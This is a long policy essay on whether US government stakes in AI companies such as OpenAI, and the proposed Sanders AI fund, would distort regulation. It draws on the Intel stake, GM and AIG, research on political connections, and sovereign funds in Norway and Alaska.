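Share prices are also much more visible than tax receipts, because anyone can look up the price of a listed company, while nobody publishes a daily estimate of the tax OpenAI will pay over the next 20 years. Trump told reporters in June that he "should be a stockbroker", citing his Intel deal, and a president who takes credit for gains won't want to be blamed for a loss.

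The incentive would be far stronger under the Sanders bill. A rule that cut the value of every covered company by 10% would cost the $7 trillion fund $700 billion. If Congress were sending the full 5% a year to the public, each person's annual payment would fall from about $1,029 to $926. Voters would notice, and the companies would tell them which rule had caused the drop.

### Blocking a dangerous model

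By the summer of 2026, the government was already deciding which models companies could release. The export controls of 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the public. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wide release in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the arrangement as "voluntary" in name only.

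Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked to Altman about GPT-5.6 on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman had also discussed the proposed government stake in OpenAI with him, according to a Financial Times story summarised in CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*. None of this shows that the government approved the model in return for shares, and a source told Axios that officials had intervened because of what the model could do. But if the government had already owned part of OpenAI, outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether the stake had influenced the decision.

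Suppose the government owns 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and its testers find that OpenAI's next model can break into hospital networks. Blocking the model for three months sends customers to Anthropic, and $100 billion of market value moves with them, so the government loses $5 billion. If the testers instead find the same fault in Anthropic's model and block it, $100 billion moves the other way and the government gains $5 billion, even though the danger to hospitals is the same.

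A shareholder has some reason to be careful, since a disaster could ruin OpenAI. But the share price would reflect only the damage OpenAI expected to suffer or pay for, and much of the harm from an attack on hospitals would fall on patients.

Stan reports that Trump told TIME he might take shares in AI companies and, in the same interview, threatened penalties for rogue AI agents. Owning a stake distorts a government's decisions about fines much less than its decisions about bans. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and fined it $1 billion, the Treasury would collect the whole fine and lose about $50 million on its shares. A ban would also reduce the value of those shares, but it would bring in no money to offset the loss.

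### Conflict of interest, cronyism and bribery

Bloomberg conflates several problems that need different remedies. Any official who had to rule on OpenAI's model while the Treasury owned OpenAI shares would have a conflict of interest, even if they did nothing wrong. If they approved the model because Altman was on good terms with the president, that would be cronyism, whether or not the government owned any shares. If OpenAI had promised them money or a well-paid job in return for approval, that would be bribery.

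Large companies can have an advantage over small ones even when every official is honest. If each new model has to pass a $20 million safety test, a company with $20 billion in sales spends 0.1% of that on each test. A start-up with $10 million in sales can't afford one.

A public stake creates a conflict of interest by itself. It also makes cronyism easier to excuse, because an official who favours OpenAI can claim to be protecting taxpayers' money. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, expects companies to spend more time "currying favor with Uncle Sam" and less on their customers. A public stake is less closely connected with bribery, because shares given to the Treasury don't enrich an official personally, and someone who wanted to bribe an official could do it without giving the public anything.

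The Center for American Progress raises a different danger, that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. That conflict of interest would be personal, so banning public stakes would not prevent it.

### Why OpenAI would give away shares

Bloomberg sees OpenAI's offer as a sign of big companies' influence over the rules, while OpenAI says it wants the public to share in AI's gains. According to Axios, Altman also wrote in the Financial Times that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", so he was not openly asking for lighter regulation in return.

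If OpenAI gave the government 5% of its shares, its other owners could still come out ahead. They would keep 95%, so they would break even if the company's value rose by 5.3%, or about $45 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion. Faster approval of new models or a large government contract might be worth that much. Under the Sanders bill, a company would have to double in value for its owners to break even, which may be why a company would volunteer 5% of its shares but not 50%.

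An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI was also suspicious, telling Axios that the offer read more like a "political move" to win favour than a way to benefit the public. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make the same accusation in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They think AI billionaires expect to get back more than they give up, through government policies that protect the public's new investment. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* adds that a small slice of equity may cost a company less than an antitrust case or a forced break-up.

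But Altman first suggested the idea in early 2025, more than a year before the government began holding back models, so he can't have devised it to get GPT-5.6 approved. He also wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% each, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which would have removed any advantage over them that OpenAI gained from its own gift. Altman may well be sincere about sharing the gains, but Bloomberg's objection would still apply, because the government would have the same reason to protect its shares whatever the donor's motives.

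### Start-ups

Equal stakes in the leading companies could make things worse for start-ups. Suppose the government owns 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and a start-up invents a much cheaper way to train models. If the four companies lose $100 billion in value to the newcomer, the government loses $5 billion. Its tax on profits would not expose it to such a loss, because the start-up would eventually pay tax on the profits the others lost. Officials asked to exempt small companies from an expensive test would then have a financial reason to refuse.

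The Sanders bill would weaken this incentive by giving the public a half stake in any AI business with sales above $200 million, including successful start-ups. But founders and investors would know they would lose half their ownership once sales passed that threshold, so some would invest less or sell to a foreign buyer before then.

Research on Italian companies supports Bloomberg's general fear about politics and competition. In *Connecting to Power* (2023), Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti used data from 1993 to 2014 and counted a firm as connected if it employed a local politician. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to be connected, but much less likely to innovate. Connected firms survived longer and grew faster in jobs and revenue, but not in productivity.

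Successful firms might attract more politicians, so the economists also compared firms connected to politicians whose parties had narrowly won local elections with firms connected to politicians whose parties had narrowly lost. Connections again helped firms survive and grow but did not make them more productive. Across the economy, the gains from connections were smaller than the losses from slower growth and from workers and money staying in less productive firms.

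But the firms in *Connecting to Power* gained their influence by hiring politicians, which didn't require the government to own their shares. The paper is therefore good evidence that political connections protect established companies, but only indirect evidence that government stakes would make the problem worse.

### Whether governments go easy on what they own

The closest evidence on that question comes from industries where governments regulate both public and private operators. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) describes David Konisky and Manny Teodoro's comparison of more than 8,000 American power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break clean air rules and 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations. When they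 broke the rules, they were 20% less likely to be fined. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement.

These results fit Bloomberg's argument, but some of the differences are small, and the probable causes have little to do with share prices. Konisky points out that public operators often need political approval to raise money for repairs, which may make regulators sympathise with them. OpenAI can raise money from investors, so officials would have less reason to sympathise with it.

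However, a pollution study by Earnhart and Jacobson, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, found that government-owned facilities mostly responded more strongly to inspections and penalties than private ones did. Government-owned wastewater facilities other than municipal plants also had fewer violations.

European telephone companies are a better parallel, because many of them had both private and state shareholders. New companies had to pay the former monopoly to connect calls to its network, and a regulator controlled the price. They tended to pay more in countries where the state owned more of the former monopoly, but the effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government. *Regulation and state ownership*, a study of the years 2000 to 2004, found only weak evidence that companies with state owners got more favourable prices. So the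 conflict of interest probably did some harm in telecoms, but less than Bloomberg's "will corrupt" suggests, and independent regulators seem to have reduced the harm.

There is little research on the recent American stakes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports about 30 announced deals, most of them too new to judge. An early Axios analysis of nine companies, reposted in Briefly's *Trump government stakes give Midas touch to companies*, found that shares of the publicly traded ones had risen by an average of 85% since news of their deals broke.

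Investors may have expected government favours. But some of these companies also received public money, and several were in industries whose shares were rising anyway. The analysis did not compare them with similar companies that had no deal, so it can't separate these causes. Still, the analysis helps explain why other companies would want a deal.

### A model of politicians and firms

The best-known theory of how politicians influence companies supports only part of Bloomberg's argument. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) distinguishes between cash-flow rights, which are a claim on profits, and control rights, which are the power to decide what the company does. A share usually carries both, but a government can also get control rights through regulation.

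In their model, a politician wants a company to employ more people than it needs, because the extra workers or their unions will support the politician. The company's manager wants profit. The politician gains B(L) from L unneeded jobs, pays a political cost C(T) for subsidies that cost the Treasury T, and may receive a bribe b. The manager acts for the private shareholders, who own a fraction α of the company's profit π, and each unneeded worker costs a wage w. The two then bargain over these payoffs:

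- Politician: B(L) − C(T) + b
- Manager: απ + T − wL − b

If the two can bribe each other freely, the number of unneeded jobs doesn't depend on who owns or controls the company. They agree on whatever maximizes their combined gain and use the bribe to divide it, at the expense of taxpayers, who have no part in the bargain. This is an extreme case, since bribery is illegal and no court will enforce a corrupt agreement.

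Without bribes, a politician who controls hiring can push the private shareholders' profits down to zero. Shleifer and Vishny find that such a politician will demand *more* unneeded jobs if private shareholders own more of the company. If a politician makes a fully private company waste $100 million on jobs, its shareholders lose all of it. If the government owns half the company, the Treasury loses $50 million, and the politician has to justify that loss to taxpayers. Public ownership without extra control can therefore make meddling less attractive to politicians.

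This is nearly the opposite of Bloomberg's conclusion. On this model, a 5% non-voting stake in OpenAI would do little harm, because the government already has control through its power over AI model releases. The Sanders bill is more worrying, because it would also give the government half the votes.

Shleifer and Vishny's model supports Bloomberg's complaint that politics overrides profit. They give many examples of politicians using state firms to reward supporters, and cite evidence that American municipal agencies typically employ 20% to 30% more people than private contractors for the same output. But the model deals with politicians who make companies wasteful, and doesn't cover a regulator who lets a company sell something dangerous because the profits are good.

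Bloomberg fears both, and they can happen together. In *Do Politically Connected Firms Undermine Their Own Competitiveness?*, politicians give favoured firms a better business climate, and in return the firms keep extra workers to protect the politicians from the political damage of unemployment. A firm has to keep more extra workers as it grows, which discourages it from investing. *The Costs of Political Influence* (Desai and Olofsgård, 2011) tested a similar theory on about 8,000 firms in 40 developing countries. Influential firms faced fewer regulatory barriers but had bloated payrolls and performed worse than other firms.

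AI companies employ few people for their size, so a politician might ask one for something other than jobs, such as a data centre in a state with a close election. In return, the politician could speed up approval of the company's next model, leaving the public with a badly placed data centre and a poorly tested model.

### The case for public votes

Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker, of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, share many of Bloomberg's concerns but reject his conclusion. They write that public stakes could lead private interests to intervene more in elections and bring officials even closer to business, and that a Trump-style government might use its board seats to enrich the president's family. But they point out that AI companies and their owners already spend heavily on elections without any public stakes. They would address that through campaign finance and court reform.

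If lobbyists already have too much influence over officials, public stakes could make the problem worse by giving those officials a financial reason to agree with them. This is so even though banning stakes wouldn't end lobbying.

Wilkins and Tucker's stronger argument is that public ownership would give people a say in how AI companies are run. Voters have no say in who sits on OpenAI's board or whether Google designs a model to be accurate or merely to keep people using it. Public directors could vote on such questions, or on whether a data centre runs on gas or wind, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Wilkins and Tucker hope that public shares could reflect what people want as citizens, in addition to what they already express as customers through markets.

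They approve, for example, of the Trump administration using its partial control of U.S. Steel to make the company reopen a unionised plant in Granite City, Illinois. Bloomberg would presumably call that politics overriding profit. Both descriptions are fair, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether elected officials should have that power over a company. Putting the data centre in a swing state is the same kind of decision, so anyone who welcomes the steel plant's reopening needs a way to tell the two apart.

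Voting shares could also make AI safer. Regulators depend heavily on what a company tells them, while a director can ask to see internal test results before a model is ready for release. A commission with half the votes could delay the release even if the president wanted it to go ahead. Five percent of the votes would usually be too few without a board seat or a veto.

The government held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June without owning shares in either company, so an administration willing to intervene may not need shareholder votes. The Sanders bill requires its public directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it can't stop members of Congress from considering the money they hope to spend. Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect a public fund to support Nvidia's chip sales with "the same zeal" as private investors. Their prediction overlooks the bill's instructions to directors,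 but it may well be true of the politicians who write the rules.

### Which safeguards would help

Non-voting shares would stop the government from using its stake to choose directors or build data centres in swing states, but they would also take away the democratic say that Wilkins and Tucker want. The conflict of interest would remain, as it would under Baker's plan.

If the government owned the same percentage of each company, it would have no financial reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. With 5% of both, it would lose $5 billion on one and gain $5 billion on the other if $100 billion in market value moved between them. This would work only if every major company took part, and the government would still lose money if a safety rule lowered the value of them all.

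OpenAI's published plan includes a better safeguard, diversification. If the fund sold most of its donated shares and bought a small piece of every large American company, it would own hospitals and banks as well as the AI companies whose models might be used to attack them. A rule that made AI safer could then raise the value of some of its holdings. But the fund would have to sell its AI shares fairly quickly, because a promise to sell later wouldn't help while officials were deciding on the next model.

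Wilkins and Tucker would have Congress oversee how the government votes its shares. This could expose abuses, but members of Congress also favour particular companies and data centres. The government could also give the shares to a manager whom the president can't dismiss, but that has become much harder since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

### An independent manager after *Trump v. Slaughter*

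The Sanders bill would protect the fund's commissioners from dismissal, as Congress had long protected the heads of the Federal Trade Commission. Eleven days after Sanders published his bill, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that presidents must be free to dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in its guide, *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026).

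On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled 5–4 that the governors of the Federal Reserve could keep their protection. The bill's supporters compare its commission to the Federal Reserve, so they might hope for the same protection. They could argue that the commission would only manage investments, whereas the Federal Trade Commission makes rules, investigates businesses and sues them. Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

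Lawyers disagree about how much room that leaves. DLA Piper (2026) places the Federal Reserve in a class of bodies that don't exercise executive power, which suggests there could be others. Cleary Gottlieb thinks the Fed may be the only exception, because the *Cook* majority relied on the long history of keeping a national bank out of politics. The first two national banks were companies in which the federal government owned a fifth of the shares, so the historical parallel for a fund is slightly better than it might seem. But the Court was worried about politicians manipulating the money supply, which an AI fund wouldn't control.

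The commissioners would probably lose their protection. They would hold federal property and use it to pursue goals Congress had set, including public safety and fair competition, which looks a lot like carrying out the law. A fund that held non-voting shares and only invested would have a better case for protection.

If a court struck out only the protection clause, the president could dismiss all seven commissioners. The bill's limit of four members from one party wouldn't help much, because the president could dismiss the other three and leave their seats empty. In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that rules requiring bipartisan appointments lose their force once a president can remove members at will. A court might instead decide that Congress would not have created the commission without that clause, and strike down the whole thing.

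Congress could try giving the shares to a lower-ranking official. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), *Slaughter* does not directly address protections against removal for such officials or for civil servants, but the law firm expects people to argue that the president can dismiss them too. The official would also have a boss, probably the treasury secretary, whom the president could certainly dismiss.

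A fully independent manager would stop the president from using the public's votes to reward friends, but the president would still control the Commerce Department, which could go easy on companies in which the public owned shares. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the regulator's discretion. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear rules for restricting AI models, make the government disclose any restrictions and let companies challenge them in court. Anthropic could then contest a ban that seemed designed to help OpenAI, whether or not the government owned any OpenAI shares. Court challenges would help less if officials favored OpenAI by approving a dangerous model, because OpenAI would have no reason to sue.

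## What earlier government stakes show

By the autumn of 2026, the US government had agreed to take stakes in more than 40 companies. Bloomberg calls these deals "misguided". The best known, which Trump repeatedly cites, is with Intel, the only American company that both develops and makes the most advanced processors in the United States.

### How Intel's grants became shares

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered grants to companies that built chip factories in the United States. By August 2025 Intel had won billions of dollars in grants that the government had not yet paid. On 7 August Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, and four days later Tan met him in the Oval Office. In *An hour in the Oval Office with the CEO-in-Chief, President Trump* (Shontell, 2026), Trump says that he told Tan to "Give the country 10% ownership for free", that Tan agreed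 at once, and that Trump wished he had asked for more.

Court documents suggest that Intel faced more pressure than that. Stan (2026), summarising WIRED's reporting in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, writes that a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary prepared for Intel's directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

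Intel shareholder Richard Paisner alleges in a lawsuit that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. His suit appears to be the one that Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reported in March. A federal judge is due to hear it on 10 December 2026.

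Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice filed with the securities regulator, sets out the terms. The government would pay $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. Of that money, $5.7 billion would come from CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel placed 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released as it received the Secure Enclave money.

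Trump says the government paid nothing, while Intel's announcement calls the deal an $8.9 billion investment, but both descriptions are incomplete. The government had already awarded Intel the money, so the Treasury spent little on the shares beyond what it had already promised. But the government also lost some of its legal power to hold Intel to its promises. It agreed to treat most of the obligations attached to the grants as discharged. According to Intel, it also gave up its right to reclaim $2.2 billion it had paid the company earlier, or to share in profits from that money.

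The government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote its shares as the board recommends, except where a proposal would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. Intel warned investors that this would reduce other shareholders' influence, since its largest shareholder would nearly always vote with management. The Sanders bill would give directors the opposite instructions.

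The government did keep one means of control. It received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. At Intel's share price in early November 2026, that would have meant selling the government $13.5 billion of shares for $4.8 billion. The government can't use the warrants to block a sale of the foundry, but they make one expensive for Intel, and the penalty grows as Intel's share price rises.

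### What the stake is worth

In May 2026 Trump told Shontell that the stake was worth more than $50 billion. The table values all 433.3 million shares, including any still in escrow. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) gives the November price. Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the August price, which is what investors paid when Intel sold new shares. The September price is calculated from the figures for October's fall given in Morningstar's *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease* (2026).

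| Date | Share price | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, agreed price | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026, record close | $140.94 | $61.1 billion |
| August 2026, Intel's share sale | $95 | $41.2 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | About $120 | About $52 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion |

Trump's figures for the government's Intel stake have been higher than market prices support. On 2 July he told CNBC that "we made 60 or $70 billion", but even at the shares' record high in June the gain was about $52 billion. He still cited $60 billion in September, when the shares were worth about $52 billion. On 30 October Intel's shares had their largest one-day fall since at least 1980. A week later the paper gain was $15.5 billion, or about $46 for each American.

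The government could not have sold at the peak price, because the agreement barred it from selling for a year. It may now sell only through large public offerings. Its percentage stake in Intel has also shrunk. Intel sold 214.8 million shares to Nvidia and later issued another 242 million in August, and those two sales alone would reduce a 9.9% holding to about 9%.

### What the gain proves

The government's gain of $15.5 billion in 15 months is a very good return, but it is little evidence for or against government ownership. Much of the gain came from buying Intel shares shortly before an AI boom in chip stocks, and a private fund that did the same would have made as much. Nvidia's $5 billion stake in Intel, bought at $23.28 a share, rose to $30 billion in June and was worth $12 billion in November. Shares in two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, also hit records in June and have since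 fallen by 60% and 55%.

A high share price could even support Bloomberg's argument, if Intel's value rose because customers wanted to please the government, its largest shareholder. There is some evidence of that, since Stan reports that Shapiro told Intel to weigh the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. So the government offered its influence as part of the deal.

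Apple is the most important case. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Washington in August 2025 to argue against a 100% tariff on imported chips. During those talks, Trump and Lutnick urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Apple won its exemption after promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. Nvidia and SpaceX also signed deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

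Intel's shares rose 11% on 18 June 2026 after Trump announced that Apple would work with the company (Axios, *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple*, 2026). The rise added about $66 billion to Intel's value, bringing it to about $670 billion, and roughly $6 billion of the gain belonged to the government.

It is harder to show that the stake caused the pressure. Cook announced Apple's pledge at the White House on 6 August 2025, more than two weeks before the Intel deal, so officials, who wanted advanced chips made in America, may have been promoting Intel before the government owned any of it. But Wccftech, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting in which Trump recommended Intel to Cook and said that the government had made "tens of billions of dollars" from its stake. The meeting must have been later, because the stake had not gained nearly that much in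 August 2025. By then Trump was using the government's investment as a selling point for Intel.

Apple also had commercial reasons. Intel reportedly charged 25% less than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Apple's chips, and a global shortage had made spare factory capacity more attractive. But Intel's foundry had lost $10.4 billion in a year, and outside customers doubted its reliability. Apple might well have given Intel a small order anyway, but outsiders can't tell, and TSMC can't know whether it lost the order because of price or politics.

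There is less evidence on regulation. eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026) reports that Commerce officials were in regular contact with Intel's executives and followed its progress closely, although the stake gives them no right to information. They might have done the same for any company with large grants. No published evidence shows that the Commerce Department refused a licence to one of Intel's competitors, or eased a rule for Intel, to protect the government's stake.

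### The other stakes

No agency publishes an official list of what the government owns (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*), so counts depend on what the counter includes. In February 2026, Lincicome of the Cato Institute counted 12 companies in which the government had a permanent, direct stake (2026, *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*). Cato's count had reached 20 by June, including warrants and golden shares, according to Fortune (2026). *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, by Hillman (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations, listed 37 announced deals worth $27.6 billion at the end of July, 24 of them involving the Commerce Department. The most recent count, by the Wall Street Journal in late October, found 43 deals covering more than 40 companies, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), which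 puts the money involved at about $30 billion.

Intel accounts for nearly a third of that. Most of the rest are small holdings in mining, energy and technology companies, and they take several forms:

- Preferred shares. The Defense Department bought $400 million of them in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets (Fortune (2025) describes the purchase).
- Warrants, often alongside a loan or a grant. They cost the government little and pay off only if the company's share price rises.
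- A golden share in U.S. Steel, which carries a veto but no claim on profits.
- A share of future payouts. The government is to receive part of what Westinghouse, the maker of nuclear reactors, pays its owners above a set amount.

In several of these deals, the government also promised to use its other roles to help the company. The Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price for its rare earths for ten years and promised to ensure that all the magnets from a new factory had buyers. Taxpayer support will therefore account for part of any rise in the company's share price. The deal may still be sensible, since China dominates the supply of rare earths and can undercut any American mine, but the share price won't show whether it is.

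The Westinghouse agreement is closer to what Bloomberg fears. Wessner and Tutino, in *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, write that the administration will help with financing, land and permits and "reduce regulatory challenges". The government has therefore promised to make it easier to approve reactors in which it has a financial stake. It wanted more reactors anyway, partly to power AI, so it might have made the same promise without the stake. But if an inspector later stops work on a Westinghouse reactor, the Treasury will lose money.

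Trump also told Shontell that he would want the government to have equity in a possible railway merger. Federal regulators have to approve any merger between large railways. If the government receives shares in the merged company, it will profit from its own approval.

The government can have a financial interest in a company's sales without owning any shares. In August 2025 the administration required Nvidia and its competitor AMD to hand over 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences, according to Fortune (2025). In December Trump announced that the government would take 25% of sales there of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip.

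Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology from rivals, so officials are supposed to decide on a licence by considering what China could do with the chips. The payment gives them a reason to approve it. A stake would be a weaker incentive, because owning 5% of Nvidia would bring the Treasury only 5% of any extra value the sales created. If Bloomberg's aim is to keep money from influencing regulatory decisions, banning equity stakes while allowing such payments would miss one of the clearest cases of that influence.

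### General Motors and AIG

Governments used to take stakes in companies mostly in emergencies. *Equity Stakes* (Sancho, 2026) finds that earlier surges around the world followed banking crises, bailouts and the pandemic, but the stakes taken in 2025 did not. In the two largest American examples from the 2008 financial crisis, the government owned most of each company.

When General Motors was close to collapse, the government put in nearly $50 billion, received about 60% of the reorganised company and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares, according to MarketBeat. The Treasury sold the last shares in December 2013. Supporters of the rescue consider the loss a reasonable price for keeping the carmaker and its suppliers in business through a recession.

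AIG, an insurance company, had guaranteed huge amounts of risky debt that it could not cover. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion in September 2008 in return for a 79.9% stake. Government commitments eventually reached $182 billion, and the Treasury's holding peaked at 92%. By the end of 2012 the government had sold all its shares and made an overall profit of about $23 billion. A court ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares, but an appeals court later threw out the case because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring it.

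President Obama said he had no interest in running GM, and his administration mostly kept to that, voting its shares only on major questions. But it had made GM replace its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, before putting in more money. Members of Congress were less restrained. Barney Frank, chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, persuaded the company to delay closing a parts warehouse in his home state of Massachusetts. When GM tried to drop many of its dealers to save money, Congress gave them a right to arbitration, and GM took hundreds back.

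These are fairly small examples of what Bloomberg calls politics trumping profits. A more serious case involved safety. Some GM cars had a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and GM's compensation fund eventually linked it to 124 deaths. Federal safety officials considered the airbag failures in 2010, when the government was GM's main owner, and decided against a formal investigation. They had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no part of GM, so it is hard to blame the stake for the 2010 decision.

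The government put its first block of AIG shares in a trust with three independent trustees, but the main decisions were still political. AIG had been asking banks to accept less than full payment on its guarantees of $62 billion of securities. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York took over the talks and had the banks paid in full, which helped the banks at AIG's expense. In March 2009, after AIG paid $165 million in bonuses, the House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90%, but the Senate never passed the tax.

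### Whether ownership leads to bailouts

At GM and AIG, the bailouts led to public ownership, whereas Bloomberg expects public ownership to lead to bailouts. Both companies failed under private owners. The government rescued them because it feared their collapse would hurt the economy, and it received shares in return for the money. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which it rescued in the same month as AIG, also had private shareholders.

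A company can be too big to fail without any public stake. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" borrowing for AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark, and Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, saying that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place.

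A government stake could weaken that reasoning, since the others' success would not make up for the loss on the shares. The effect depends heavily on the size of the stake. If OpenAI collapsed from $852 billion to nothing and a $100 billion gift from the government could restore half its value, a government with 5% of the shares would regain $21.3 billion. With 50%, it would regain $213 billion, more than twice what it spent. Bloomberg's prediction is therefore plausible for the Sanders bill, but the OpenAI offer would add little to any reasons the government already had for a rescue.

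An existing government stake could also change the terms of a rescue. Old GM's shareholders lost almost everything, and AIG's kept only a small part of the company. That protected taxpayers and warned other investors. If the government had already owned shares, it would have had a reason to spare shareholders those losses.

Little research directly tests whether governments rescue companies because they own shares in them, and the closest evidence is about personal connections. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (2006), by Mara Faccio, Ronald Masulis and John McConnell, examined 450 companies in 35 countries that had a politician, or someone close to one, among their managers or large shareholders. Governments were more likely to bail out these companies than similar ones without connections, and the connected companies also performed worse afterwards. That fits Bloomberg's word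 "bloated", but a treasury owning shares in a company is a different kind of tie from a minister's personal connection to it.

Governments also sometimes let their investments fail. The Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra. When Solyndra ran short of money in early 2011, officials agreed that private investors who put in another $75 million could be repaid before taxpayers. The company went bankrupt that September, and the government lost nearly everything it had lent. Having money at stake made officials more generous for a few months, but they weren't willing to spend whatever it took to save the company.

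When Intel's foundry was losing billions, the government found it customers instead of giving it more cash. This kind of rescue is cheaper for the government and never appears in the budget. If OpenAI were in trouble, a president could steer federal contracts to it, press other companies to buy its services, or hold back a competitor's model. Much of the cost might fall on the shareholders of a company pressed to buy, such as Apple, or of a competitor, such as Anthropic.

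The Sanders bill forbids using its fund for rescues, but one Congress can't bind the next. GM's history shows that even a refusal by Congress may not prevent a rescue. In December 2008 a bill to lend money to the carmakers failed in the Senate. Eight days later President Bush announced that he would lend them $17.4 billion from money Congress had approved for the financial system. Congress had rejected that larger rescue in September, then passed a revised version four days later, after share prices plunged.

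A ban would still do some good. Lawmakers who wanted a rescue would have to vote for it publicly, and lenders who doubted it would pass might charge a risky company more to borrow. But the ban would be weakest in a panic, which is the only time anyone would need it.

### Norway and Alaska

Supporters of a public AI fund prefer to cite Norway and Alaska, where public ownership has worked for decades. The Washington Examiner correctly replies that neither place seized half of any company or appointed directors to set a company's research priorities. There are other differences as well.

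Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is worth about $2 trillion and owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. It invests only outside Norway, which keeps it from propping up local businesses. It may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one listed company. The OpenAI offer would fall within that limit, while the stake in the Sanders bill would be five times the limit.

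The fund is also meant to diversify Norway's wealth away from oil. In 2017 its managers recommended selling all its oil and gas shares because the country already depended on the price of oil, and the government later agreed to drop companies that only explore and drill. An American fund holding only AI shares would instead concentrate public wealth in one industry. If a company's shares make up 1% of a fund and fall by 60%, as Intel's did between June and November, the fund loses 0.6% of its value. If all the shares in Sanders's $7 trillion fund fell that far, the fund would lose $4.2 trillion.

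Alaska's Permanent Fund is much smaller, at roughly $80 billion. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties to go into the fund, and its managers invest the money in shares, bonds, property and private companies. The fund has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982, most recently around $1,000. But in 2016 the governor, facing a budget shortfall, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's highest court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. Payments from the Sanders fund would depend on politicians in the same way.

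Norway has a closer parallel to the Sanders bill, though the bill's supporters seldom mention it. The state owns 67% of Equinor, the country's main oil company, and has profited from it. It founded the company in 1972 and later sold a minority stake to investors, so it didn't have to take anything from existing owners. It also avoids using its votes to pursue policy. When environmental groups asked shareholders to pull the company out of Canada's oil sands, the government voted against them and called it a business decision. A company with majority state ownership can evidently be competitive, but Sanders wants the government to have votes so it can overrule business decisions.

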